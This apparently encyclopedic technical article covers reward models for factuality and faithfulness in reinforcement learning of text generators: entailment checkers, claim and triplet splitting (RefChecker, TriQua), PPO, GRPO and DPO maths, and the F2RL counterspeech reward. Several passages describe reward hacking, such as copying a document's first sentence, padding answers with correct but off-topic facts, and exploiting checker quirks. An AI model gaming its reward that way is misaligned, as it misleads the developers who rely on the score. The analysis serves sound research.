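# Reward models for factuality and faithfulness in training text generators

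## Background: factuality, faithfulness and training on a score

A reward model for factuality or faithfulness automatically gives generated text a numerical score. A factuality score is high when the text is true, and a faithfulness score is high when the text keeps to the evidence supplied with the task. Developers use these scores to train text generators by reinforcement learning. The generator writes text, the reward model scores it, and an update makes higher-scoring kinds of text more likely. The generators are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. They can write just as fluently when they are wrong, and researchers call the false or unsupported parts of their output hallucinations.

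The scoring is automatic because human checking is slow. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that a professional fact-checker needs about nine minutes to check one machine-written biography of a well-known person, and that labels for 505 such biographies cost about $2,000. A single step of reinforcement learning can require scoring a thousand texts.

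### Two kinds of agreement

Factuality is the agreement of a text with the facts. In practice, a factuality score measures the text's agreement with an outside source that the score's designers take as true, such as Wikipedia or web search results. Faithfulness is the agreement of a text with the input given to the generator, such as a document to summarize, a set of retrieved passages or a claim to defend.

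A text can be factual or faithful without being both. Suppose a news article says that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2018. The correct year is 2019. A summary that repeats "2018" is faithful to the article but false. A summary that leaves out the year and adds that Merck makes the vaccine is true, but unfaithful if the article never mentions Merck.

Real summaries often do this. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators mark the unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which garble material from the document, from extrinsic ones, which add material the document lacks. One article covered the choice of a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A model's summary correctly added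 "2016" but also invented a Member of Parliament called Zac Goldwin. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, though the share would probably be lower with today's models. More surprisingly, about 77% of the journalists' own summaries also contained something the article did not support, most of it presumably true, so a generator trained to imitate such summaries learns to add unsupported material.

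Whether a true addition is a fault depends on the task. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept it in a summary, and noted that the field had no consensus. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two standards down formally. Call the reference text R and the single checkable statements in an answer its claims. Then:

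- An answer is unfaithful if R fails to support at least one of its claims.
- An answer is factually incorrect if R contradicts at least one of its claims, or if at least one specific claim (a date, a name, a number) is untrue.

A claim can lack support without being contradicted, so a test that requires support is much easier to fail than one that only rules out contradiction. This difference causes a good deal of trouble for reward design.

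The two standards can also conflict. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) points out that supplied evidence may contradict what a model learned in pretraining, its first and largest phase of training on general text. If the evidence is wrong and the model's stored knowledge is right, a faithfulness reward favours the error. Terminology also varies. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several overlapping vocabularies, in which "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" correspond only roughly to "unfaithful" and "non-factual". Researchers also use "faithful" in an unrelated sense, to describe written reasoning that reflects the process that actually produced a model's answer. A score for agreement with a document does not measure this.

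### Entailment and the checker

One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. "The FDA approved the vaccine in December 2019" entails "the FDA approved the vaccine in 2019", and the reverse does not hold. A checker is a model that takes evidence and a claim and returns one of three labels. The claim is supported if the evidence entails it, contradicted if the evidence entails that it is false, and undecided otherwise. (Papers on natural language inference, the older name for this task, call the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral.)

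Entailment became a popular basis for rewards because it tracked human judgment better than the alternatives. In the BBC study, an entailment score correlated at 0.43 with annotators' faithfulness ratings, while measures of word overlap with a reference summary correlated at 0.20 or less. The entailment score's correlation with factuality was only 0.26, which makes sense because the checker had access only to the article.

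Using an entailment checker for the wrong standard can produce many false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers to quiz-style questions, had people label them for factual correctness, and then ran a strict entailment model that compared each answer with the short reference answer in the dataset. Between 98% and 99% of the model's errors were false alarms, and by their counts it flagged roughly 94% of the answers that the annotators had accepted. This is close to a worst case because the references were only a few words long, and richer evidence would support more of the true statements. Still, any such checker can flag true details that its evidence doesn't cover. When the team removed the extra detail from answers judged under a faithfulness-style instruction, the false alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

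A single label is too coarse for a long text, so the usual method splits the text into claims, checks each one, and counts those the evidence supports. The number of supported claims is the text's detail level, and their share of all its claims is its factual precision. A biography with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has a detail level of 15 and a precision of 0.75. FActScore, the measure Tian and colleagues trained on, is factual precision with Wikipedia as the evidence. Length is a poor measure of detail level because false claims also make a text longer.

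Designers treat the undecided claims differently. FActScore counts them as failures. The precision reward in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops them and divides the number of consistent claims by the total number of consistent and contradictory ones. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) checks the whole response at once and gives it 1 if the retrieved documents contradict nothing in it and 0 otherwise. For a text with six supported claims and four undecided ones, the three rules give 0.6, 1 and 1. If one of the undecided claims is contradicted instead, they give 0.6, 0.86 and 0. Under the first rule, a generator gains by leaving out whatever the evidence does not cover. Under the other two, it can gain by replacing a checkable statement with one that the evidence does not cover.

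### From a score to a trained generator

Training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Training then proceeds in a loop. The policy, meaning the generator under training, samples answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. An update to the policy's parameters makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the updated policy then samples new answers.

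Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern that most later work follows. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on human demonstrations, trained a reward model to predict which answers human labellers preferred, and then used that model's scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. Systems built for factuality or faithfulness often replace this reward model with a checker, or use both, and the rest of the training loop can stay the same.

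What the loop tries to maximize is usually this:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer sampled from the policy π, r the reward, and π₀ the starting model. E is the average over prompts and answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy moves toward answers that were rare under the starting model. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence counts against the reward, and the amount subtracted, β times the KL divergence, is the KL penalty.

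In a simple example of the trade-off, a model has two possible answers to a question, one right (reward 1) and one wrong (reward 0). It starts with a 50% chance of giving each, and β is 0.5.

| Probability of the right answer | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The best point is near 88%. Past it, each further gain in reward costs more in drift than it brings in.

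The KL penalty is useful even though it can stop a model short of always being right, because the reward is only a measurement. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving the quality it was meant to measure. For example, Maynez and colleagues warn that a document always entails its own first sentence, so a "summarizer" that copies that sentence gets a full entailment score. The KL penalty discourages such outputs when they are far from what the starting model would have written. Suppose a trick answer wrongly receives a reward of 1 and had a starting probability of 1%. Moving entirely to that answer gives a divergence of log 100, about 4.6. The deduction is then 2.3 with β at 0.5, which outweighs the reward, but only 0.18 with β at 0.04, which does not. Coefficients in real runs tend toward the low end (Chen, Asai and colleagues used 0.001 for the larger of their two models),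 so the penalty is at best a partial defence against a bad reward.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

The objective does not settle how to take each step. For years the standard answer was proximal policy optimization, or PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO first needs an advantage for each token: how much better things turned out than expected. The expectation comes from a value model, a second network trained alongside the policy to predict reward. PPO then looks at the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the policy being updated and its probability under the policy that produced the sample, and maximizes

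min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and ε is a small number, typically 0.2. The clip function holds the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token had probability 0.10 and a positive advantage, the update gains by raising it to 0.12 and gains nothing beyond that. If the advantage is negative, the incentive runs out at 0.08. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way, say by making a good token rarer: the unclipped term then applies, and the full pressure to correct the mistake remains. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

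Language-model training commonly uses both clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping limits how far one update moves the policy from its previous version, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy ends up from the starting model after thousands of updates.

PPO's value model is often as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for mathematical reasoning. Instead of using a value model, GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the reward is factual precision, four answers scoring 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 get advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update but moves the KL penalty from the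 reward to the loss.

GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of an answer, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so when the reward comes from a checker, a true sentence in a mostly false answer is penalized along with the false ones. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. Precisions of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 yield exactly the same advantages as the four above, even if the differences are only noise in the checker. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, leave that division out.

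Both algorithms need a live reward, a score for each fresh answer while training waits. That can be painful. VeriScore, a claim-checking pipeline that searches the web for evidence, took about two minutes per answer until Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reworked it to run in under five seconds. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, avoids the wait. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a model can learn straight from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, with an ordinary classification loss:

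−log σ( β · log[π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β · log[π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] )

Here y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ is the rejected one, and σ is the function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the starting model, more than that of the rejected one. Under the usual model of how preferences arise, minimizing this loss leads to the same optimum as the KL-penalized objective. To use DPO for factuality, Tian and colleagues sample several answers per prompt, score each answer once, and label the higher-scoring answer of each pair as preferred, so ten answers give up to 45 pairs.

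The drawback is that the pairs become outdated as training changes the policy, because they contain the starting model's outputs. On mathematics problems, Shao and colleagues found that a simple fine-tuning method worked better with fresh samples from the current policy than with samples from the starting model, with the difference emerging late in training.

### Several scores in one reward

Few developers want a generator that is truthful and nothing else. The common solution scores several aspects separately, such as factuality, relevance and fluency, and adds them up:

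R(x, y) = w₁ · r₁(x, y) + w₂ · r₂(x, y) + … + wₙ · rₙ(x, y)

The weights w set how aspects trade off against one another, but an aspect whose scores vary over a wide range can dominate the sum even if the designers did not intend it to.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues give a clear example, and the reasons for each term are instructive. If F is the number of supported claims in an answer and T the number of all its claims, their reward for a well-formed answer is

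F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · [1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0]

Rewarding precision alone encourages short answers, because an answer with one safe claim scores 1.0, while one with 40 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.8. Under the formula's first two terms, with λ set to 0.1 for example, the short answer scores 0.57 and the long one 1.16. But rewarding detail also let a model score well by adding correct facts that didn't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is answered that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Its precision and detail level were both high. The third term is meant to guard against such answers.

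### Why preference rewards do not secure truth

One might hope to skip all this and let a general preference reward do the work, on the theory that people prefer true answers. They may well, when they can tell. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested what happens in practice with Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in its version with 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. The fine-tuned model then graded its own sampled answers for how well they followed the instruction, and DPO trained it on the resulting pairs. In a general test of instruction following, a judge model preferred the new model to its predecessor in 73% of comparisons. The answers changed as follows on three sets of factual prompts (claims are averages per answer):

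| Prompts | Supported claims | False claims | Factual precision | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1 → 24.6 | 26.8 → 35.0 | 44.7% → 42.3% | +22% |
| Alpaca Fact (general questions) | 16.7 → 22.9 | 29.0 → 34.6 | 38.6% → 41.6% | +64% |
| FAVA (knowledge-heavy questions) | 21.2 → 28.1 | 25.8 → 26.8 | 54.4% → 52.9% | +69% |

False claims rose on all three, but precision fell on only two, so this doesn't show that preference training makes a model less truthful across the board. It made the model produce more claims, both true and false. The new biographies each contained about eight more false statements. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a reward that reduces everything to one number and favours long, detailed answers.

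The grader in that experiment was a model, but human preferences have a similar weakness when labellers cannot easily check the facts. Ouyang and colleagues found that their final models invented facts less often than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarization, where the output can be compared with a source text. But those models had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison with GPT-3 does not show that preference training caused the drop.

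Training a model to prefer more accurate text can make it less accurate. In a pilot with a smaller Llama 2, Lin and colleagues used DPO to make the model prefer biographies written with the help of retrieved documents (precision 55%) over its own unaided ones (39%). Its precision fell to 23.5%. When they instead trained it on pairs of its own samples ranked by FActScore, precision was 41.6%. Their plausible explanation is that the retrieval-assisted texts contained facts the model had not learned, and that using them trained it to make claims it had no basis for.

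With the 70-billion-parameter model, training on pairs chosen only for factuality raised the precision of biographies to 47.1%, but the resulting model won only 41% of comparisons against the preference-trained version. Training on both factuality and preference pairs raised the win rate to 51.7% but lowered precision to 44.9%. Choosing the factuality pairs by a weighted sum, the instruction score (1 to 5) plus five times the factuality score (0 to 1), did about as well, with a win rate of 50.1% and a precision of 45.1%. The full FLAME method, which also changes the supervised stage, reached a precision of 47.9% with no loss in instruction following. Some of the gain comes from leaving out details. Asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the preference-trained model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one.

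## Checking a text triplet by triplet: RefChecker and TriQua

To count supported claims, a system must split the text into claims and judge each one, and it can make mistakes at either step. FActScore and VeriScore write each claim as a short sentence. *REFCHECKER* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a triplet made up of a subject, a relation and an object. Hu, Ru and colleagues built the RefChecker system to detect hallucinations, not for training, but a list of labelled claims is easy to convert into a reward.

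Triplets are appealing because each one holds a single fact, which makes their boundaries clear. It is hard to specify how much a short sentence should contain, and the short sentences that a model extracts from one text often overlap, so one error can count twice.

### From a sentence to labels

RefChecker consists of an extractor and a checker, and both can be ordinary language models following a prompt. Suppose a model answers a question with "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine, made by Merck, in 2018." The extractor receives the question and the answer, along with instructions to list the triplets in the answer, one per line, regardless of whether they are true.

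The checker then compares each triplet with a reference text. Suppose the reference is "In December 2019 the FDA approved the first vaccine against Ebola." The result would look something like this:

| Triplet | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (FDA, approved, first Ebola vaccine) | Supported | The reference states it |
| (first Ebola vaccine, made by, Merck) | Undecided | The reference names no manufacturer |
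| (FDA approval of first Ebola vaccine, occurred in, 2018) | Contradicted | The reference gives 2019 |

The approval triplet already has its three parts, so the date needs a separate triplet, and the extractor has to make the approval its subject. In one of the prompt's two worked examples, the unveiling of a Tesla robot similarly becomes the subject "Announcement of Optimus". In the other, the answer is only "11 years", so the extractor has to take from the question who spent that time and where.

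If the reference has several passages, support from any one of them is enough, and a contradiction counts only when no passage supports the triplet. (The counterspeech system F2RL averages over its evidence passages instead.)

### From labels to one number

Hu and colleagues describe three ways to combine the labels. The first reports the share of triplets with each label, which is a third each here. The second scores a supported triplet 1, an undecided one 0 and a contradicted one −1, then averages the scores, which gives 0 here. The third and strictest gives the whole text the worst label of any triplet, so the sentence counts as contradicted.

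These would behave quite differently as rewards. Under the −1/0/1 score, the sentence about the vaccine gets the same score as one with three undecided triplets, and a policy can offset a false claim by adding a true one. The share of triplets with each label distinguishes those cases, but training needs a single number, and using only the supported share gives factual precision again.

Zero tolerance provides little training signal, because a text with one false claim in 50 gets the same label as a text that is false throughout. It also compounds the checker's errors. If a checker wrongly labels one true triplet in 20 as contradicted, and its errors are independent, it will reject 64% of texts that contain 20 triplets, all of them true.

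### How reliable the two parts are

Hu and colleagues collected 2,100 responses to 300 prompts from seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Llama 2. Six language-processing specialists labelled about 11,000 triplets from these responses. For 23% of the triplets two people gave a label, and they agreed 95% of the time. The prompts fall into three settings:

| Setting | What the model receives | Reference | Contradicted triplets |
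|---|---|---|---|
| Zero context | A question | A Wikipedia paragraph with the answer | 25% |
| Noisy context | A question and retrieved web passages | Those passages | 13% |
| Accurate context | A document to summarize or answer from | That document | 6% |

The zero-context setting tests factuality, and the other two settings test faithfulness. The error rates are higher than ordinary use would produce because the team picked the prompts that most often led four models to hallucinate.

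Extraction was the easier step. GPT-4 Turbo judged that 92% of the triplets from a GPT-4 extractor were true to the response, and that they covered 89% of what it should have extracted. After fine-tuning on 10,000 responses, Mistral 7B, a small open model, scored 91% and 85% and took 1.7 seconds per response instead of 8.7. But at 85% coverage, about one claim in seven never reaches the checker, so the policy is not penalized if that claim is false.

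Checking is harder, and the best checkers gave the right label for 79% to 81% of the triplets. These included the small entailment model AlignScore and classifiers that read the internal states of Mistral 7B. GPT-4 was right on 75% and Claude 2 on only 52%. On macro-F1, which averages the scores for the three labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones, the best checkers reached only about 60 out of 100. Most triplets in the two settings with context are supported, and the checkers did worst on the less common labels, which are the ones a reward is supposed to detect.

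### Does the size of the unit matter?

To compare formats, Hu and colleagues cut the same responses into sentences, sub-sentences (the short claims that FActScore uses) and triplets, ran seven checkers on each version, and combined the labels with the zero-tolerance rule. They summarize the outcome as a gain of about 10 points of macro-F1 for triplets over checking the whole response at once. Sentences gained about 5 points, and sub-sentences came out 3.5 below sentences. The scores they list for each checker are less uniform:

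| Checker | Whole response | Sentences | Sub-sentences | Triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
| AlignScore | 46.1 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 57.6 |
| Claude 2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 34.6 | 41.0 |
| Average of all seven | 47.4 | 52.4 | 47.5 | 55.0 |

Across all seven checkers, using triplets instead of whole responses gains 7.7 points on average. The gain is about 10 points only if Claude 2, which did worse with triplets, is left out. GPT-4, the best judge of whole responses, gained only 3 points, which suggests that splitting mostly helps checkers that struggle with long inputs. The comparison may also favour triplets somewhat, because the annotators labelled triplets and the correct label for each response came from combining those labels.

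### What a triplet leaves out

Hu and colleagues acknowledge the format's limits with the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. An extractor can put the year in a separate triplet, as with the vaccine, but it isn't required to, and conditions and exceptions are just as easy to lose. They also note that some hallucinations are errors of reasoning, which a format made of small local facts handles badly.

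Fang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling*, give the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for proposing the theory of relativity." This yields two triplets, one for Einstein proposing relativity and one for him receiving the Nobel Prize. Both are true, but the sentence is false because he won the prize for something else. To catch such errors, they join the triplets of a text into a graph and judge each one together with its neighbours.

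A related problem arises when a claim refers to something without naming it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking*, discuss a claim that the man who produced the album *Arabia Mountain* co-wrote a song that Lily Allen sang. A model that splits this into separate sentences checks whether "the man" produced the album without identifying him. Their system, GraphFC, uses placeholders for the unnamed song and man, which gives the triplets (x₁, was sung by, Lily Allen), (x₂, produced, *Arabia Mountain*) and (x₂, co-wrote, x₁). It starts with the triplets that have the fewest unknowns, uses the evidence to identify x₁ as the song "Littlest Things" and x₂ as the producer Mark Ronson, and then checks the third triplet with both names filled in.

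Using GPT-3.5 for every step, GraphFC scored a macro-F1 of 77.9 on claims that combine two facts from different articles, compared with 72.7 for splitting the claims into sentences. On claims that combine four facts, the scores were 71.4 and 60.9. GraphFC also turns the evidence into triplets, so the two methods differ in more than the format of the claims.

The most important limit for faithfulness rewards is that a checker may rely on its own knowledge even though its prompt tells it not to. Hu and colleagues tested this by blanking out the relevant name or fact in the reference, so that the right label should have become "undecided". In the accurate-context setting, Claude 2 gave that label to only 11% to 13% of the triplets, GPT-4 to 53% to 56%, and a small entailment model to 54% to 63%. The checkers gave the remaining triplets a verdict that the reference could no longer justify. A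 faithfulness reward built on such a checker is partly a factuality reward, with the checker's memory as the source. It will pass unsupported additions that agree with that memory, and it may penalize a text for correctly repeating a document that conflicts with the checker's memory.

### TriQua: triplets with qualifiers

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) addresses the loss of times and conditions when a sentence is split into triplets. Its example is the statement that, as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments. RefChecker puts the population in one triplet and the year and the exclusion in two others. A checker given only the population triplet may compare the figure with one for another year. VeriScore preserves the meaning by keeping everything in one sentence, but then one wrong detail makes the whole claim fail.

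TriQua keeps the triplet and attaches qualifiers, which are labelled details such as a time, a place, a cause or an exception. A qualifier must modify the triplet itself, not another qualifier, and a general fact about the subject or object should become a separate triplet. The checker receives the triplet and its qualifiers together, gives them a single label, and lists any parts that failed. The triplet and each qualifier count as separate units for scoring. The score is the fraction of units that are supported, after merging repeats.

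In the vaccine example, TriQua would produce (FDA, approved, first Ebola vaccine) with the qualifier "time: 2018", plus the triplet about Merck. The checker would accept the approval but reject the year and the manufacturer, so the score would be 1/3. A system that wrote two sentences, one with the approval and its date and one about Merck, would score 0 because each sentence contains an error.

Liu and colleagues tested the score on 157 ChatGPT biographies in which people had already judged each fact, using each of five open models as both extractor and checker. TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 0.079 to 0.085 on average, depending on the model, compared with 0.085 to 0.101 for RefChecker and 0.087 to 0.090 for VeriScore. TriQua was closest with every model, though it beat RefChecker by less than 0.003 with the largest Qwen model. Its advantage seems to come from partial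 credit. When the team scored each triplet and its qualifiers as a single claim, the average difference with the largest Qwen model rose from 0.082 to 0.092.

The formats differ more on harder text. On 200 long answers about subjects like virology and business, 98.5% of TriQua's facts kept the meaning of the source, according to one judge model, against 97.0% for VeriScore and 92.9% for RefChecker. RefChecker extracted 5,198 facts from those answers, about half as many as TriQua (10,032) or VeriScore (10,686). A reward for detail would therefore depend heavily on the extractor.

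### When splitting does not pay

Checking a claim whole remains a strong alternative to splitting it. Liu and colleagues also tested the systems on about 1,600 short claims that came with their evidence, and asking the model about the whole claim scored highest with all five models. With the largest Qwen model, the macro-F1 scores were 86.2 for the whole claim, 85.9 for TriQua, 83.6 for VeriScore and 81.1 for RefChecker. The splitting systems reject a claim if any one part fails, so they reject too many claims. But when Liu and colleagues read 50 claims that only TriQua had rejected, they judged 23 to be flawed in the first place, so part of TriQua's lower score comes from errors in the test.

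*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits a sentence only where that seems useful. The system links the entities in each sentence into a small graph. If the graph is compact and connected, the checker judges the sentence whole. Otherwise it judges each linked pair, with the full sentence as context, and runs a new search for the pairs it could not settle. On 2,468 sentences covered by all the compared systems, with GPT-4o-mini as the checker, ElementCheck and VeriScore were about equally good at telling supported sentences from the rest (balanced accuracy of 73.8% and 74.4%). ElementCheck did better when the systems also had to separate contradicted sentences from undecided ones (57.1% against 51.8%).

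Much of the checker's success came from the second search. With a single search and no sorting of sentences by complexity, it caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences. With a second search for the doubtful parts, it caught 52%. Giving it more results from the first search didn't help. Better evidence may therefore improve a reward more than a better claim format would.

Splitting a text into claims still has an advantage for training that these accuracy tests don't measure. If the checker is good enough, separate verdicts on 20 claims make it possible to rank texts that all contain some error.

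### What an 80% checker does to a reward

How good is good enough? Suppose a checker is right 80% of the time about supported claims and 80% of the time about unsupported ones, with independent errors. If a text's true precision is p, its measured precision will on average be

0.8 · p + 0.2 · (1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6 · p

so every real difference between two texts shrinks to 60% of its size. Take two texts with 20 claims each, of which 16 are supported in text A and 15 in text B. Their true precisions are 0.80 and 0.75, and their average measured scores are 0.68 and 0.65. But chance alone moves each score by about 0.09 (one standard deviation), three times the gap. Text A gets the higher score in about 52% of comparisons, the two tie in 15%, and text B wins in 33%. If A had four more supported claims than B instead of one, it would win 77% of the time and lose 13%.

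In DPO, a third of such pairs would therefore train the model toward the wrong preference. GRPO has a similar problem. If every answer in a group has a true precision of 0.80, the measured scores still spread by about 0.09, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that noise into full-sized advantages.

The errors do average out, slowly. It takes about 70 comparisons like the one between A and B before the average gap is twice its own margin of error. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this for GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 for each answer. The quantity that matters is

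J = (share of right answers the checker accepts) − (share of wrong answers it accepts)

which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the checker above. The average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as J is positive, their model predicts that training heads for the same place as with a perfect checker, only more slowly. At zero it drifts, and below zero it makes the policy worse. Their experiments on Python programming showed the same turning point at zero.

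Other programming runs suggest that moderate noise is tolerable in practice. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best average unit-test score was 0.892 when the checker had a 5% error rate in each direction, 0.899 at 15% and 0.869 at 30%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences mean little.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this. One is that 80% accuracy does not guarantee a J of 0.6. In RefChecker's accurate-context setting, roughly 85% of the triplets were supported, so a checker that labeled every triplet as supported would have been about 85% accurate with a J of zero. The best real checker there was 86.5% accurate. Its J was surely well above zero, since its macro-F1 was far higher than a constant label could achieve, but we can't infer that from its accuracy alone.

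The other reason is that real checkers don't err at random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger may ruin the policy. In one controlled experiment on arithmetic, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". After training, only 0.6% of the policy's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% when the checker was clean. Checkers can also get worse as the policy gets better. One checker rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a stronger generator.

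RefChecker's known weaknesses look like ones a policy could exploit. If a checker has learned a popular misconception, it will approve it every time, and resampling won't average the error out. A policy could also learn to drop the year from a claim, or to make false links between true facts. Adding more checkers helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models together were worth about two independent votes.

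## Counterspeech trained on triplet and faithfulness rewards: F2RL

Counterspeech is a direct reply to a hateful post, meant to limit the harm without removing the post. Some counterspeech uses humour or rhetorical questions, and some uses facts. In *F2RL* (short for "factuality and faithfulness reinforcement learning"), Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write the factual kind, using a reward that includes triplet checks like RefChecker's.

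Wang and colleagues use the running example of a post that calls Jews cheap, greedy and materialistic. One reply says that Jews donate 100 billion dollars a year, which they class as a factuality error because the figure is invented. Another describes early Jewish settlement in Charleston. That may be accurate, but it doesn't answer the post, so they class it as a faithfulness error. The reply they want opens with the counter-claim that Jews are often philanthropists and supports it with the verifiable fact that the Jewish Federations of North America raise and distribute more than $3 billion a year. Earlier systems for answering misinformation, MisinfoCorrect and RARG, scored factuality with trained classifiers. Wang and colleagues argue that such classifiers often lack objectivity and don't generalize well.

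### From a hateful post to a reply

A language model first writes five short counter-claims, with instructions to leave the facts for later. The same model compares them in several rounds of voting, then turns the claim with the most votes into five search queries. A retriever called Contriever uses these queries to collect Wikipedia passages. BGE M3, an embedding model, represents each text as a list of numbers and ranks the passages by their similarity to the claim. The generator receives the five best passages along with the post and the claim.

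Wang and colleagues also train the ranker after each retrieval. For a claim c, they take passages with high BGE scores as positive examples and passages with low scores as negative ones, and then minimize

−log( exp(s(c, e₊)/τ) / Σ exp(s(c, e)/τ) )

Here s is the similarity score, e₊ is a positive passage, the sum runs over all the sampled passages, and τ is a temperature that controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss falls as the claim moves closer to its positive passages and further from the negative ones. But the examples are chosen using BGE's own scores, so this training seems more likely to sharpen BGE's existing ranking than to correct it.

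The prompts also introduce a bias that Wang and colleagues don't discuss. The vote selects the claim that would counter the post most effectively, which may not be the one most likely to be true, and the queries are designed to retrieve only evidence that supports it. An overstated counter-claim could therefore end up with five supporting passages and no opposing ones, even if Wikipedia contains evidence against it.

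F2RL starts with supervised fine-tuning. The existing datasets had no replies built around a claim and its evidence, so GPT-4o wrote one for each post in the training set, and five volunteers checked and revised them. The generator learned to imitate these replies through LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. PPO then trained this model for three epochs. The KL coefficient began at 0.2, far above the 0.001 that Chen, Asai and colleagues used for their larger model, so the penalty probably kept the policy fairly close to the supervised model.

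### The reward

Let x be the post, c the claim and y the reply. There are N_E evidence passages, and an extractor finds N_T triplets in the reply. The factuality reward is

r_fact = (1 / (N_E · N_T)) · Σₑ Σₜ Ckr(e, t)

where Ckr(e, t) is the checker's probability that passage e entails triplet t. The formula pairs every triplet with every passage and averages all the probabilities. Contradicted and undecided triplets both count as close to zero.

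The faithfulness reward is a sum of three terms:

r_faith = f(x, y) + s(c, y) + (1 / N_E) · Σₑ s(e, y)

The term f comes from a stance classifier that Wang and colleagues trained, and it is the probability that the reply opposes the post. (They call this "faithfulness to hate speech", an odd name for disagreeing with it.) The other terms are the reply's similarity to the claim and its average similarity to the passages. The similarity function is apparently BGE M3 again, since the paper uses the same symbol for both. The total is

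r = γ · r_fact + (1 − γ) · r_faith

with γ between 0 and 1. The paper doesn't give the value of γ or name the extractor and the checker, which makes the training run hard to repeat.

Under the usual definitions, r_fact is closer to a faithfulness score than a factuality score, because the checker compares the reply with passages the generator received as input. It measures factuality only as far as those passages are accurate and cover what the reply says, so a true statement that none of the five passages mentions scores no better than a false one.

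### What averaging over passages rewards

Suppose that only one of the five passages supports a triplet, and that the checker gives it a probability of 0.95 for that passage and 0.05 for each of the others. RefChecker's rule would count the triplet as supported. In F2RL it earns (0.95 + 4 × 0.05) / 5 = 0.23. Wang and colleagues don't work through such cases, but the consequences follow from their formula:

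| Passages that support the triplet | Score for the triplet |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.05 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.23 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.41 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.59 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.95 |

A policy therefore earns more reward by repeating what all the passages share than by quoting a precise fact from one of them. In the running example, all five passages might support "Jewish organizations give to charity", which would earn 0.95. The $3 billion figure might appear in only one passage and earn 0.23, although it is the detail a doubtful reader could check.

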